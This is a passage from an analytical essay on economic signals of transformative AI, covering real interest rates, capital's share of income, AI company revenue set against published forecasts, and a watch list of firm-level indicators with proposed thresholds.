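Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, have a stronger claim to lead. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand higher returns. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out this argument formally in 2025. A standard formula from growth theory shows the effect:

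real interest rate = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is their impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors were certain of 10% growth, it would be 11%. But if they saw a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth over the next decade, the ten-year rate would rise from 3% to only about 3.6%.

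A rise that small could easily come from monetary policy or government borrowing, so interest rates become a clear signal only once investors are fairly confident. The tracker classes them as mild evidence, above their historical average but not decisively. Their advantages over firm data are that bond prices are available every day and that forecasters know which way rates would move.

The historical record is mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated average real interest rates on short-term company debt.

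| Period | Average real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1870–1893 | 7.8% |
| 1894–1930 (electricity) | 2.6% |
| 1931–1970 | −0.2% |
| 1971–2003 (computers) | 2.8% |

Rates were almost three points higher in both technological eras than in the years between them, but they were highest before electricity spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau attribute those earlier rates mainly to undeveloped financial markets. The middle period, when rates were low, also included the Depression and the Second World War, so technology explains at most part of the pattern.

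Transformative AI would move capital's share of income in a clearer direction than any other indicator, because the share would approach 100% if machines did all the work. But it measures the transformation more than it warns of it. It was also rising long before modern AI, and one explanation that doesn't involve AI is the growth of what Autor and colleagues call superstar firms, which pay out a smaller share of their income to workers.

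AI developers' revenue responds much sooner. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of the year may turn out to be too high.

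These comparisons are informative because people wrote down their forecasts first. Everyone expected revenue to grow, so growth alone would hardly change anyone's mind, but growth well above the forecast in a very fast scenario is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Few forecasters have published firm size numbers that can be checked this way.

AI revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it, and a bubble would raise it too. At $100 billion a year, it is still less than 0.1% of world output, and if it doubled every year it would take between three and four years to reach 1%. Firm measures are most useful as a check on revenue. If companies spend far more on AI while new firms keep hiring and organizing as before, the spending has probably not yet changed how firms work.

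### A watch list

Each measure below has a predicted direction and could change in a way that is hard to explain without AI. The proposed thresholds are based on the sizes of past changes, and a forecaster should set them before the next figures appear.

| Measure | Predicted change | Threshold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at new firms one year after founding, in exposed industries | Fewer | 20% below the earlier trend, relative to less exposed industries, three years in a row | The gap closes while AI use keeps rising, or appears in only one country |
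| Value added per employee in exposed industries, after inflation | Higher | Growth three points a year faster than in other industries for three years | Output stays flat and the whole rise comes from job cuts |
| One-person businesses with over $10 million in revenue, as a share of those with over $1 million | Higher | The share rises by half within two years in tax data or on several platforms | The rise appears on only one platform |
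| Manager's time per employee in teams given AI at random | Less | 25% less than in other teams | Work gets worse, or managers just work longer hours |
| Average C4 in industries that use AI, excluding AI suppliers | Higher | Three points in five years | Industries that use little AI show the same rise |
| Coordination of AI agents, measured by how output grows as copies are added | Higher | A score of 0.9 | The score stays below 0.7 while single agents keep improving |

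The 20% threshold for new firms is about twice the fall consistent with Bena and colleagues' figures for entry and employment. A three-point rise in C4 over five years is larger than the average rise in any of the six sectors Autor and colleagues studied. For AI agents, a score of 0.9 is far above the 0.48 to 0.68 in Ord's experiments, but still below the level at which one giant firm could take over a large market.

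The spread of a change across industries matters as well as its size. Electricity, for example, raised productivity growth in almost every branch of manufacturing at once. A 20% drop in the size of new firms would more likely have a software-specific cause if it happened only in software than if it also happened in law, accounting, design and insurance.

The measures on new firms, value added and one-person businesses could all respond to the same shock, so a forecaster should treat them as one signal. The test of AI agents is more independent because it takes place outside the economy. If both the test and this group of measures passed their thresholds and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.7, a 20% probability would rise to about 41%. Concentration would probably change too late to add evidence before a fast arrival. It could still help afterward by showing whether the changes among small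 new firms had spread to the companies that make most of the sales.
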